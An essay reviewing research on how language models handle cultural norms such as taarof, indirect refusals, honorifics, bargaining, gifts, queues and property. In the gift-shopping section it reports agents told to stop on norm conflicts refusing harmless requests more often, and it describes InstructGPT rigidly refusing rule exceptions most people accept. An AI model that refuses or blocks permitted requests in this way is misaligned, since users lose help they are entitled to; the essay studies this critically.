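Some of the successes look more like set phrases than good manners. In one of Llama's replies after DPO, the speaker refuses to let a friend buy popcorn at the cinema and explains, "You're a guest in our home, it's the least I can do." Sadr and colleagues count this as a success because the speaker insists on paying, but the explanation might confuse an Iranian friend, since they aren't in the speaker's home.

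Training on Persian text in general had much less effect than training on taarof. Dorna scored slightly lower in English than Llama 3, the model it came from, and gained slightly less from Persian prompts. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, compared later versions of both models on a wider range of Persian customs and superstitions. They wrote 81 pairs of scenes, and the model had to say whether each scene followed Persian tradition. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room and the younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats.

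The original Llama model recognised 63% of the correct scenes and rejected 73% of the violations. The version with further Persian training, Dorna2, recognised 91% but rejected only 30%. Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that Persian training damaged the model's reasoning about customs. However, a model that simply says yes more often will also gain on one kind of scene and lose on the other. A standard measure separates the two:

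*d*′ = *z*(share of correct scenes accepted) − *z*(share of violations accepted),

where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. This gives about 0.94 for Llama and 0.82 for Dorna2, a difference that could easily be chance with 81 pairs. The Persian training made the model much readier to agree, but it may have had little effect on the model's ability to tell good manners from bad.

### Soft refusals in India

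*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) fairly objects that taarof is one narrow kind of interaction within one culture. In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) offer a broader test. They had native speakers write 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, then gave the items to five open models, including the recent Gemma 4. The models mostly had to work out what someone meant, whereas models in the taarof study had to reply.

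Several items resemble taarof. When a young relative at a Malayalam wedding took a gift of cash while saying, "This wasn't necessary", the models interpreted his words as a refusal. When a Tamil host asked a departing guest what the rush was, the models interpreted this as a question about an emergency. When a Hindi speaker answered an invitation with "Let's see, I'll try", they predicted that she would come, although Hindi speakers would recognise a polite no. Politeness also depends on forms of address. In Malayalam, a friend's older sister is "Anjana chechi", which adds a word for elder sister to her name, and calling her just "Anjana" is disrespectful.

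On multiple-choice questions with a clearly literal wrong option, the models chose that option in 59% of their wrong answers, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They seem to have taken the words at face value. English manners can't fully explain this, because an English speaker who says "We'll see, I'll try" about a party is often declining too.

The results depend heavily on the question format. On Hindi requests, refusals and similar acts, the models got 90 to 100% of the multiple-choice questions right. They scored 45 to 73% when they had to read a remark and decide whether a statement about it followed, contradicted it or did neither. Each of these scores rests on only about ten items. Many scores on questions about social conventions in this second format were around 22%, which is worse than guessing. Either the models consistently misread the remarks or some of the official answers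 are debatable. It is hard to tell which, because Singh and colleagues report no scores for people who took the same test.

### Honorifics in Japanese and Korean

Models may handle politeness better when the grammar marks it. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested TinySwallow, a Japanese model with only 1.5 billion weights. He wrote 56 items on honorifics. Each had two possible continuations and two scenarios that differed in who was speaking to whom. The model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario on 93% of the items.

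This is a good result for such a small model, and next-word prediction may explain it. Japanese speakers choose a level of politeness in almost every sentence, so the training text is full of examples, whereas ritual refusals appear only occasionally. But Braun wrote the items himself and tested only one model, which was built for Japanese. The model's preference changed on only 43% of the indirect refusal items, though he attributes this to a flaw in the test, where the polite and blunt continuations differed in length.

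LLM judges can also misread honorifics. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found that they often confused two neighbouring levels of Korean politeness, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Their agreement with people rose from 0.69 to 0.94 once a simple program checked the verb endings. Like Polite Guard, the judges missed something that a local listener would notice. A short list of rules fixed most of the problem here because Korean verb endings show the politeness level directly, but checking endings could not identify a taxi driver's insincere offer.

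Judges that apply Brown and Levinson's categories to other languages could have the same weakness. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), an LLM judge sorted models' bargaining moves by politeness strategy. Of the moves that threatened the other side's face, sellers made 96% baldly in English and 88% in Korean. For buyers, the figures were 55% and 48%. The models seem to soften their demands slightly more in Korean. But a Korean demand with no apology or hedge can still have a deferential verb ending, and a judge applying Brown and Levinson's categories may count it as bald.

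## How do models handle bargaining and gifts?

A buyer can word an offer politely and still insult the seller with the amount. People also have norms about how much to offer, when to refuse, and what they owe someone who has been generous. Experiments with people show that these norms vary a good deal between cultures, sometimes in ways an outsider wouldn't expect.

### What people offer and what they refuse

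Economists often study bargaining with the ultimatum game. The first player receives a sum of money and offers the second player a share. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. If she refuses, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so the first player could safely offer almost nothing. University students, however, most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

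*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared bargaining between two people with trading in larger markets. In all four cities, the markets settled where economic theory predicts, and people's earnings did not differ by country. Bargaining outcomes departed from the theory in every city and differed between countries. Local norms seem to have more influence when two people have to agree than when many buyers and sellers compete.

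The differences between groups of students were modest, however, and students in different countries may lead rather similar lives. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, therefore took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The stakes were worth at least a day's wages, and the players didn't know who their partners were. Six of the societies show how varied the results were:

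| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, were the most generous, with an average offer of 57%. (They divided packs of cigarettes, because playing for money would have looked like gambling.)

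Low offers offended people in some societies but not others. Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were 30% or less, and nobody refused any of them, whereas the Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and the Gnau refused offers of more than half the money about as often as offers of less than half.

The usual explanation is that a gift creates a debt. In much of Melanesia, the region that includes Papua New Guinea, people gain status by giving. Someone who accepts a large gift, even an unwanted one, has to repay it later and ranks below the giver until then. Turning down 60% of the money makes sense if accepting it would create such a debt. The players in this game were anonymous, so nobody could have collected it, and the responders were probably following a habit from daily life. Henrich and colleagues found that people in many of the other societies also played much as they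 dealt with each other in everyday life.

Some of the variation may come from how the researchers ran the games. One researcher explained the rules to the Aché by comparing the game to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, which may have encouraged equal offers. But large differences remained when Henrich used the same procedure in three places. The average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles.

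Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family. A player's sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict offers across the whole sample. Differences between societies accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers.

### The same games in four languages

No study seems to have tested how language models bargain with the Gnau. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models bargain with one another in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model played every other model in three types of game, 30 times per role in each language, for 4,320 games in all.

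In this version of the ultimatum game, the players had about 100 units to divide. They could exchange several messages before settling, so the opening offer was not always the final one.

| Language | Acceptance rate | Opening offer | First player's earnings | Second player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 63.3 | 33.4 |
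| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 58.6 | 35.3 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, but the drop in Hindi could be due to chance. The opening offer was significantly lower in Punjabi than in any of the other languages. Acceptance was lower in Gujarati even though the average opening offer was almost exactly the same as in English. Games in all three Indian languages lasted about half a turn longer.

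The earnings suggest that fewer games collapsed than the acceptance rates imply. If the pot is 100 units and a refusal leaves both players with nothing, then

average total earnings = 100 × share of games that end in a deal.

The two players' earnings add up to 98.3 in English and 93.9 in Gujarati, which implies deals in about 98% and 94% of games. The acceptance rate counts only proposals that the second player accepted, so it may miss games in which the first player accepted a counter-offer. Measured by total earnings, the gap between English and Gujarati is 4.4 points, about half the 8.6-point gap in acceptance rates. Neither player's average earnings differed significantly between English and any of the other languages.

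The language made even less difference to how buyers and sellers split the gain from a sale. In the second game, the buyer's maximum price was 20 units above the seller's minimum, so they had 20 units of gain to divide. Sellers got 7.1 of these in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Negotiations took slightly longer in Punjabi than in English (3.4 rounds versus 3.1).

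The choice of model mattered far more than the language. Playing the seller in English, GPT-4o got between 19 and 20 of the 20 units, while GPT-3.5 got less than one. In Gujarati, GPT-4o's share fell to between 13 and 17 units, still far more than GPT-3.5's.

In the third game, the players swapped two kinds of resources. The models exchanged about 19 units in each of the Indian languages and 16 in English, yet each player ended up with roughly 30 units in every language. Sinha and colleagues describe the extra trading as richer exploration, but it could equally be wasted effort, since it left nobody better off.

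The English games are also an imperfect comparison because they lacked an instruction used in the other languages, which told each model to "speak and bargain only in" that language and to negotiate accordingly. Being told to bargain may prolong a negotiation in any language. The instruction can't explain why opening offers were lower in Punjabi than in Hindi or Gujarati, because it was the same for all three apart from the language named. When Sinha and colleagues reworded the instruction twice and then wrote it in the target language, Punjabi still had the lowest opening offers.

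### Why a change is not the same as accuracy

Even if models really do open lower in Punjabi, that wouldn't show that they have learned how Punjabi speakers bargain, because no Punjabi speakers played these games. The lower offer would be an improvement if people in Amritsar opened with 38 units on average, but if they opened with 50, the models' English offer would be closer.

Human results from elsewhere can't settle this. The models' English offer of 43.3 is close to the students' average of 40 to 45%, but the students had only one chance to accept or refuse and usually played for real money. A language also doesn't identify a single culture where a model is used, since people speak Punjabi in both India and Pakistan.

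Some of the results may also be due to weaker language comprehension. A model that understands Gujarati less well than English may refuse a reasonable offer because it has misread the offer or the rules. The models wrote between 90% and 98% of the turns in the required language, but they may not have reasoned equally well in every language. Sinha and colleagues say that their results are not evidence about human negotiation or cultural norms. They attribute the differences to patterns in the training text, though they didn't trace them to that text.

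To test the models' accuracy, researchers would have to recruit speakers of each language, have them play the same game for the same number of rounds, and compare their offers and refusals with the models'. Comparing offers alone would not be enough, because the Tsimane and the Gnau made nearly identical offers on average, yet the Gnau refused 40% of offers and the Tsimane refused none.

### English and Korean sellers

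The newer study *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* found a much larger effect of language. Gemini 3.6 Flash played both buyer and seller, negotiating over 12 items, such as cars, phones and furniture, from American Craigslist advertisements. Some buyers were told to be cooperative, some were told to be headstrong, and the rest were told neither. Half of the sellers were told that they needed cash quickly. The table shows how often the two sides reached a deal.

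| Buyer's instruction | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All buyers | 52.5% | 77.3% |

The buyers' first offers were almost the same in both languages. The difference came later, mainly because sellers gave way more in Korean. To compare items with different prices, the study placed each agreed price on a scale between the two sides' private targets:

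position = (price − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target).

The average was 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean. If a buyer hoped to pay $100 for a bicycle and the seller hoped to get $200, those averages would mean prices of about $151 and $126. The comparison is rough because failed negotiations have no price, and many of the Korean deals came from situations in which the English negotiations usually failed.

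Changing from English to Korean led to more deals, while changing from English to Gujarati or Punjabi led to fewer accepted proposals in the ultimatum game. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' buying and selling game, some prices suited both sides, and the models agreed at least 97% of the time in every language. In the Korean study, the seller's target was higher than the buyer's, so at least one side had to give up its target to make a deal.

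A model that treats its target as a limit will walk away if it can't reach that target. With English buyers given no special instruction and sellers in no hurry, 32 of the 36 negotiations failed, and the buyer walked out in 28 of those. If the Korean word for "target" sounds more like a hope and the English one more like a limit, that alone could change many outcomes. The personality instructions were translated too, so "headstrong" may be milder in Korean. Because buyer and seller always used the same language, it is impossible to tell whether the Korean buyer or the Korean seller caused the difference.

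A second model, Qwen 3.7 Flash, also agreed more often in Korean (49% of negotiations) than in English (35%), though the uncertainty range for that difference extends down to zero. Its sellers also conceded more in Korean.

The researchers translated the advertisements into Korean but kept the American locations and dollar prices, so neither model was bargaining in a Korean market. Because no Koreans negotiated over the same items, we don't know whether a seller in Seoul would find the Korean-speaking model sensible or far too ready to give in. But for someone who lets a model sell their bicycle, choosing Korean instead of English could change both the chance of a sale and the price.

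### Refusing a present, opening it, and bribery

Bargaining at least ends with an agreement on what each side owes. People offering a gift often leave this unsaid, so a foreigner can't always tell what the offer means.

In several societies, it is polite to refuse a present at first, and the giver is supposed to insist, as in Iranian taarof. A giver who takes the first refusal literally may seem to have been hoping for it, and a receiver who accepts immediately may seem greedy. But some refusals are sincere. A Gnau villager may refuse a gift to avoid the debt it would create, and pressing it on him would make things worse.

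Customs also differ on when to open a present. If the receiver opens it at once, the giver can see how pleased they are. Waiting, as in the Indonesian birthday example, spares both of them embarrassment if the present is a disappointment and prevents guests from comparing what they brought. Wrong advice from a model on this will usually cause only brief awkwardness.

Bribery is more serious. Many ordinary gifts create an obligation to give something back, so what the giver expects is a better test of a bribe than whether they expect anything at all. A neighbour who accepts a basket of fruit may owe a basket of fruit next year, but an official who accepts one from a builder may be expected to approve a building permit, and she has no right to trade that approval for a gift. The recipient's job, the timing, the value and any secrecy therefore matter more than the object.

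People in different societies may agree that bribery is wrong and still disagree about whether a particular gift, such as an envelope of cash for a surgeon after an operation, is a bribe. Local custom doesn't always make a gift legal. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibits companies from corruptly giving foreign officials anything of value to win business. A company can defend a payment by showing that it was lawful under the written laws of the official's country, but not merely by showing that it was customary there.

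A model might treat a customary present to a teacher as corrupt, or excuse a payment to a customs officer as local tradition. It could also apply a correct norm to the wrong person. Insisting after a first refusal is good manners with an Iranian host, but a model would be giving bad advice if it told a supplier to insist after an inspector turned down a gift. Tests of models' gift-giving have mostly covered etiquette, so they reveal little about how well models distinguish gifts from bribes.

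### Numbers, colours and ticking clocks

In NormAd, the etiquette test covering 75 countries, models were consistently weakest on gifts and did best on eating. They did poorly on gifts even when Rao and colleagues supplied the rule, so not knowing the custom can't be the whole explanation. Supplying the rule narrowed the gap for only some models.

Rao and colleagues examined the failures and found that gift norms were often very detailed, covering the presentation, number and colour of gifts. Under a rule against white wrapping and sets of four, for example, four blue cups in red paper would be unacceptable because of their number, so a model that checks only the colour will get the answer wrong. By contrast, a rule about eating with the right hand requires only one check.

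People can apply such rules when given them. Two graduate students from India who had the rules gave the official answer in 96% of 480 situations, though this figure covers all the topics, not just bargaining and gifts. Some of the models' errors may also come from doubtful questions in the test. Online workers who checked a sample of its situations, rules and answers confirmed them 84% of the time on average.

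A shopping assistant faces a harder problem, because nobody tells it that a custom is relevant. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this called CASA. In one request, a user wants to buy a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a dying person", so a clock is an unlucky present, particularly for a birth. In another request, a user wants to buy a bottle of wine for a friend in Iran, where alcohol is illegal.

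GPT-4o wrote the requests, which covered 17 countries, and three native speakers from each country checked the norms. Qiu and colleagues then gave the requests to some models as ordinary chatbots and to others as agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. The agents had to use a simulated shopping website. GPT-4o judged whether each response recognised the problem.

In a second test, the user asked for a present for the new parent without mentioning a clock, but the website offered only loud clocks. A culturally aware agent should have searched elsewhere or stopped. The table shows the results for shopping requests.

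| Model | Noticed the problem as a chatbot | Noticed it as an agent | Chose an unsuitable item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 12% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 3% | not reported |

All but one of the models noticed the problem less often when acting as agents. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an agent concentrates on extracting search terms from the request. "Clock" and "loud" are useful search terms, but the fact that the friend lives in China doesn't seem to help with the search.

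GPT-4 identified 48% of the problems, instead of 22%, when the instructions described the chatbot as having cultural and social awareness. The same change raised its score as an agent only from 5% to 7%. Telling agents to stop if a request broke a cultural norm, and giving them two worked examples of culturally sensitive requests, raised GPT-4's score to 32%. But its success rate on harmless requests, such as one for a baby blanket, fell from 91% to 72%.

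An agent could avoid buying the clock because it is bad at shopping online, rather than because it is aware of the custom. Qiu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on 10,000 questions and answers about cultural customs, and it then chose an unsuitable item only 7% of the time, down from 25%. But when they read its responses, they found that it often just searched for a phrase from the request or gave up early. The agents were also poor at using websites in general. GPT-4o completed fewer than 10% of a set of ordinary shopping and forum tasks.

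The norms leave room for judgment. A friend in China may have asked for that clock, and a user who grew up there may know the superstition and not care. A good assistant would mention the problem briefly and let the user decide. Refusing to search would be excessive for a clock, though more reasonable for illegal alcohol. Qiu and colleagues tried to exclude norms that people within a country disagreed about, but their score for noticing a problem doesn't measure whether the response was proportionate.

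### Why gifts can be both the best and the worst topic

In the taarof study, all the models did best on gifts. This is compatible with NormAd's results because the two tests cover different parts of gift-giving. The Iranian scenarios mainly required a single decision about what to say, such as whether to decline an offer or insist on one, and similar rituals in several other cultures could have helped the models learn this. The NormAd questions often depend on the gift's colour or number, so knowing how to refuse politely doesn't help. In CASA, models must also notice that a custom matters while carrying out another task. A model that can decline a gift politely might still order a clock for a new mother in Shanghai, where clocks are considered unlucky gifts.

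The rankings are also relative, so they are weak evidence of how good the models were. "Best" in the taarof study means better than the same models did on other topics, and most of their replies were wrong where Iranians expect the ritual. In NormAd, the models did "worst" compared with their results on eating, visiting and basic manners. The answer formats also differed, since the models chose from fixed answers only in NormAd. Finding out whether models are better at refusing presents than at choosing them would require testing both skills in the same country, with the same models and the same kind of answer.

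## How do models judge queue-jumping and taking things without asking?

Someone who steps to the front of a queue, or takes a spade from a shed while the owner is out, acts without getting anyone's consent. Whether this is wrong depends on who was entitled to the place or the spade, and societies differ on that. A model that has learned only one society's answer may call a man a thief for using his cousin's spade, or tell a visitor to help himself in a village where he ought to ask.

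### Places in a queue

In Cuba, people joining a queue often ask who is last and then go and sit in the shade. When a woman who has done this comes back and steps in front of a foreigner, he may think she has pushed in, although everyone else knows the place was hers.

Physical queues have unwritten rules too. In 1969 the psychologist Leon Mann, who studied Australians waiting overnight for football tickets, called the queue a miniature social system. Some of the people he studied kept their places by leaving a box or a sleeping bag.

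In an experiment published in 1986, Stanley Milgram and his colleagues tested how people defend a queue. A member of the team went up to a line in New York, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", and stepped in. When there was one intruder, someone objected in about half of the lines, even counting dirty looks. With two intruders, someone objected in 91%, according to the summary in *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* Objections were rarer when the person right behind the intruder was another member of the team, who said nothing. People further back seem to have left it to the person most directly affected to object, so their silence is poor evidence that they approved.

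People in a queue also object to more than the delay. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) asked fans waiting overnight for a good spot at a concert about imaginary intrusions. The Psychologist reports that fans said they would be equally upset whether the intruder got in ahead of them or behind them, although an intruder behind them would not affect their place. The researchers thought that fans might also fear that the whole queue would break down.

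*The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) describes queuing as a puzzle because people in a queue are mostly strangers and no law makes them wait their turn. Scholars usually explain informal rules as the product of close-knit groups whose members can punish one another. The rules of queuing also have exceptions that depend on the occasion. In some European stations, a traveller who is about to miss a train may go straight to the ticket window, but doing the same in a queue for rationed goods would cause an argument.

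Most of this research comes from Australia and the United States. Experiments that repeat the same intrusion in several countries are hard to find, so there is little human evidence to check whether a model correctly describes how Italians or Egyptians queue.

### When taking is not theft

Anthropologists have written much more about property. Much of the sharing that gives foragers a reputation for generosity happens because somebody demands a share, as Peterson (1993) points out in *Demand Sharing*. When a hunter comes home with meat, his neighbours may simply tell him to hand some over. Some researchers called such transfers "tolerated theft", on the theory that the hunter gives up meat that isn't worth defending. Peterson instead stresses the social meaning of the demand. By demanding meat, a person also asserts that she is close enough to the hunter to have a claim on it. The Ik hunters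 who went out alone were avoiding such claims.

In Fiji, relatives can ask one another for goods or labour under a custom called *kerekere*. They have to ask, but the person asked would be ashamed to refuse. An outsider who sees a man leave with his cousin's outboard motor while the cousin looks unhappy might conclude that the man bullied him into giving it up. Customs like these differ in whether the taker has to ask, whether the owner can refuse, and whether the thing has to be returned.

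In 1788, an English court ruled that the poor had no general right to glean, which means to gather the grain left in a field after the harvest. Gleaning without permission was unlawful, but villagers went on gleaning well into the next century, and many saw it as their right rather than as theft. The law can also allow something that people think is wrong, as when it lets someone keep a thing that his neighbours think he should have given back.

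Custom can matter in law too. Under England's Theft Act 1968, taking something isn't dishonest if the taker believes the owner would have agreed, or that nobody could find the owner by taking reasonable steps. The first rule could protect the man with the spade if cousins in his family always share tools. The second often protects someone who pockets a coin in the street. So when a user asks a model whether something is stealing, a good answer may have to cover the law and what people nearby will think separately.

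### Children and dolls

Some ideas about ownership seem to be widespread. In *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures* (2014), Rochat, Robbins and colleagues showed 176 children aged three and five a series of quarrels between two dolls over a toy. They varied the dolls' claims from one quarrel to the next and asked the children whose toy it was. The children came from richer and poorer parts of Atlanta and Rio de Janeiro, the streets of Recife, a nursery in Shanghai and a village in Vanuatu, in the South Pacific.

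| Claim of the first doll | Children who said the toy was that doll's |
|---|---|
| Had made the toy | 84% |
| Had seen it from home every morning | 76% |
| Was poor, while the other doll was rich | 66% |
| Grabbed it first, while the other doll saw it first | 48% |
| None (a comparison story) | 53% |

At every site, between 79% and 100% of the five-year-olds chose the maker. Each site had only 9 to 17 children of that age, and the preference fell just short of statistical significance in Vanuatu and at two of the Brazilian sites.

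Rochat and colleagues had expected first contact to be the most universal claim, but the children's choices in that story were close to chance. One doll was the first to see the toy and the other was the first to touch it, so the result doesn't show that children ignore who had something first.

Sites differed most in whether children shared the toy. When it could be separated into two equal pieces, 42% of the Shanghai children divided it at least once, while children in Vanuatu and on the streets of Recife almost never did. Rochat and colleagues had predicted that the Vanuatu children would divide it more than the others, because their small community shares a great deal. A model would have made the same mistake if it had predicted that children from a collectivist village would split things equally.

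Children also act on these ideas. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, Kanngiesser reports an experiment with 152 children aged five to seven in four societies. When a partner was watching, most took their own things and left the partner's alone.

### Seventeen thousand wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested what adults do with a stranger's lost property. They handed in 17,303 wallets at hotels, banks, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. Each time, a research assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, gave it to the employee at the counter and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

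Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In three countries the team also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate there rose to 72%. The 299 people who predicted the American results expected the opposite, guessing on average that 73% of employees would report an empty wallet and only 55% would report one with the larger sum.

Surveys in Britain, Poland and the United States suggest why employees were more likely to report a wallet that contained money. People said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held money, and even more so if it held a lot. A key made no reliable difference to this feeling, although employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key. Failing to report a wallet can therefore feel more or less like theft depending on what the finder stands to gain.

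Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%, and Scientific American identifies the two extremes as China and Switzerland. The measure relied on the custom of contacting strangers by email, so the rates are not simply a ranking of honesty, though a model trained on news coverage of the study may repeat them as one.

A Chinese team therefore repeated the experiment and also checked whether it could get the wallets back. *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023) reports an email rate similar to the original experiment's, but much higher honesty when measured by recovery. The news portal NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do Chinese people rank last for honesty?") gives the figures as 27.4% emailed and 77.8% recovered. Many employees had apparently kept the wallet safe until someone came for it.

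Keeping a wallet safe isn't perfect evidence of honesty either. Among the recovered wallets that had held money, 13% of those whose finder hadn't emailed were missing some of it, compared with 5% of those whose finder had, though that gap could be chance (*p* = .07).

Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, replaced the email address with a code that opened the messaging app WeChat. Employees then reported 59.3% of wallets, none of which held money. In the 2019 experiment, the Chinese rate for such wallets was 7%. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because their study covered only Beijing and Shanghai and changed other details, including adding messages that encouraged some finders to report the wallet. They also found that some people suspected that a lost wallet was a scam, especially if it was empty, so someone who leaves such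 a wallet alone may be cautious rather than dishonest.

### Exceptions to the rule, in 2022

The best-known test of how models judge queues and property comes from *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether models can tell when people would let someone break a rule. It has 148 short scenarios: 66 about cutting in line, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property, and 28 about an invented rule against jumping noisily into the pool at a summer camp. The right answer to each is the one most of the people surveyed gave.

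The queue scenarios came from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022). They varied how long the queue-jumper would delay others and how badly he needed to go first. 5% of people would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front, but 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. In the property scenarios, a stranger pays or threatens a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's house or garden. 3% thought it acceptable for Hank to break all the windows for $100, while 87% thought it acceptable for him to paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son's life.

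Jin and colleagues scored the models with a measure called F1. For each answer, yes or no,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the model's uses of that answer that were right, and *R* is the share of the cases calling for that answer in which the model gave it. They then averaged the two scores, weighting each by how often that answer was correct. The main model was InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

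| Method | Queue scenarios | Property scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering no | 33 | 71 |
| Guessing at random | 45 | 58 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 42 | 70 |
| InstructGPT, led through several questions | 62 | 71 |

The questions in the last row were about the rule's purpose, whether the act would defeat it, and who would gain or lose. They helped the model a good deal with queues. With property, the model did no better than a program that always answers no, which scores well because people allowed the damage in only a fifth of those cases.

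When InstructGPT was asked directly, 99% of its mistakes were refusals to allow an exception that most people accepted. Its explanations usually quoted the rule and ignored the new circumstances. Today's models are so much more capable that these scores are only of historical interest, but this kind of mistake is still worth looking for, because a model that rigidly applies "ask before you take" will be wrong wherever custom gives permission in advance.

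The test can't show whether the models' judgments would fail in another culture, because everyone surveyed lived in the United States. Jin and colleagues describe the queue rule as limited to a particular culture and the property rule as one that many cultures share. Many cultures may indeed share a rule against smashing a neighbour's windows. But in their stories, the house belongs to the neighbour alone and only he can give permission, and customs like demand sharing differ on such points.

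### Who owns the amber?

No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared models' judgments of queue-jumping or theft with those of people in several countries. The closest is *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 42 ownership disputes, all in Chinese, to 108 people in China and to 24 models or versions of models. Each divided 100 points among the rival claimants.

To compare two answers, they calculated the share of the points on which the answers agree,

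similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares that the two answers give to claimant *i*. If one person splits an object 70 to 30 and another gives the first claimant everything, the similarity is 0.7. On average it was 0.70 between two people, 0.70 between a person and a model, and 0.83 between two models.

The averages hide some clear disagreements. In one dispute, someone digs a piece of amber out of a public beach, but a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and a stranger finds it later. The typical Chinese answer gave the stranger all 100 points. The models split into two groups, one typically giving him 70 and the other 40.

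People and models also weighed the circumstances differently. When someone had made something out of another person's material, people gave the maker 43 points less if it was a gold necklace than if it was a rabbit woven from grass. The models gave the maker only 21 points less. In disputes where someone had held another person's property for a long time, the models gave the holder 16 points more if others had come to regard him as the owner, while people gave him about 4 points less. The paired stories also differed in other ways, so these gaps can't be attributed to gold or reputation alone.

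The results don't support the conclusion that the models were applying Western ideas of property in China. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came closest to the Chinese participants, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are also Chinese, were slightly further from them than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were. The models' main tendency was to divide things more evenly than people did, which could simply be caution. Xiao and colleagues didn't ask people in other countries, so they couldn't tell whether the models' answers fit another country better.

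### A test that would fill the gap

A better test would hold a story fixed and change one detail at a time. Arif and colleagues have already done this for etiquette by changing only the sentence that names the country or the one that states the norm. For property, the story could be that a man needs a spade, goes to his cousin's house, finds nobody home, takes the spade from the shed and goes back to work. Three details would change:

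- the country, here an invented P or Q
- the owner, who is either a cousin or a neighbour the man barely knows
- the custom, where the story says that people in this village use each other's tools without asking, says that they always ask first, or doesn't mention it.

This makes 12 versions. People in P and Q would read only the versions set in their own country and say whether the man did wrong. They would also guess what their neighbours would say, since a norm depends on what people believe about one another. They would answer separate questions about whether he broke the law and whether people there would call him a thief. The model would estimate the local answers for every version and for extra versions that name no country.

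The results below, for the versions that don't mention a custom, are invented. They give the percentage of local people who say the man did wrong and two models' estimates of that percentage.

| Country and owner | Local people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, neighbour | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| P, cousin | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Q, neighbour | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Q, cousin | 20 | 35 | 60 |

Model A is off by 15 points every time, while Model B is off by 12.5 on average, so a simple error score would rank B first. But B would tell someone in Q that most people condemn taking a cousin's spade, when four in five accept it. What B misses is that kinship matters more in Q than in P. The size of that difference is

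(neighbour − cousin in Q) − (neighbour − cousin in P).

For local people this is (70 − 20) − (80 − 60) = 30 points. It is also 30 for Model A, but zero for Model B. Model A has a shifted default, meaning its answers are too strict but change by the right amount when the country or the owner changes. Taking 15 points off all its estimates would correct it. No such adjustment would help Model B, which gives the same answers for both countries.

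Model B may not have learned the custom in Q, or it may have learned it and failed to use it. A direct question about whether relatives in Q usually ask before borrowing tools would help show which. If B gets such questions wrong, it probably hasn't learned the custom. If it gets them right but still answers 60, and also answers 60 when no country is named, it is giving its default answer.

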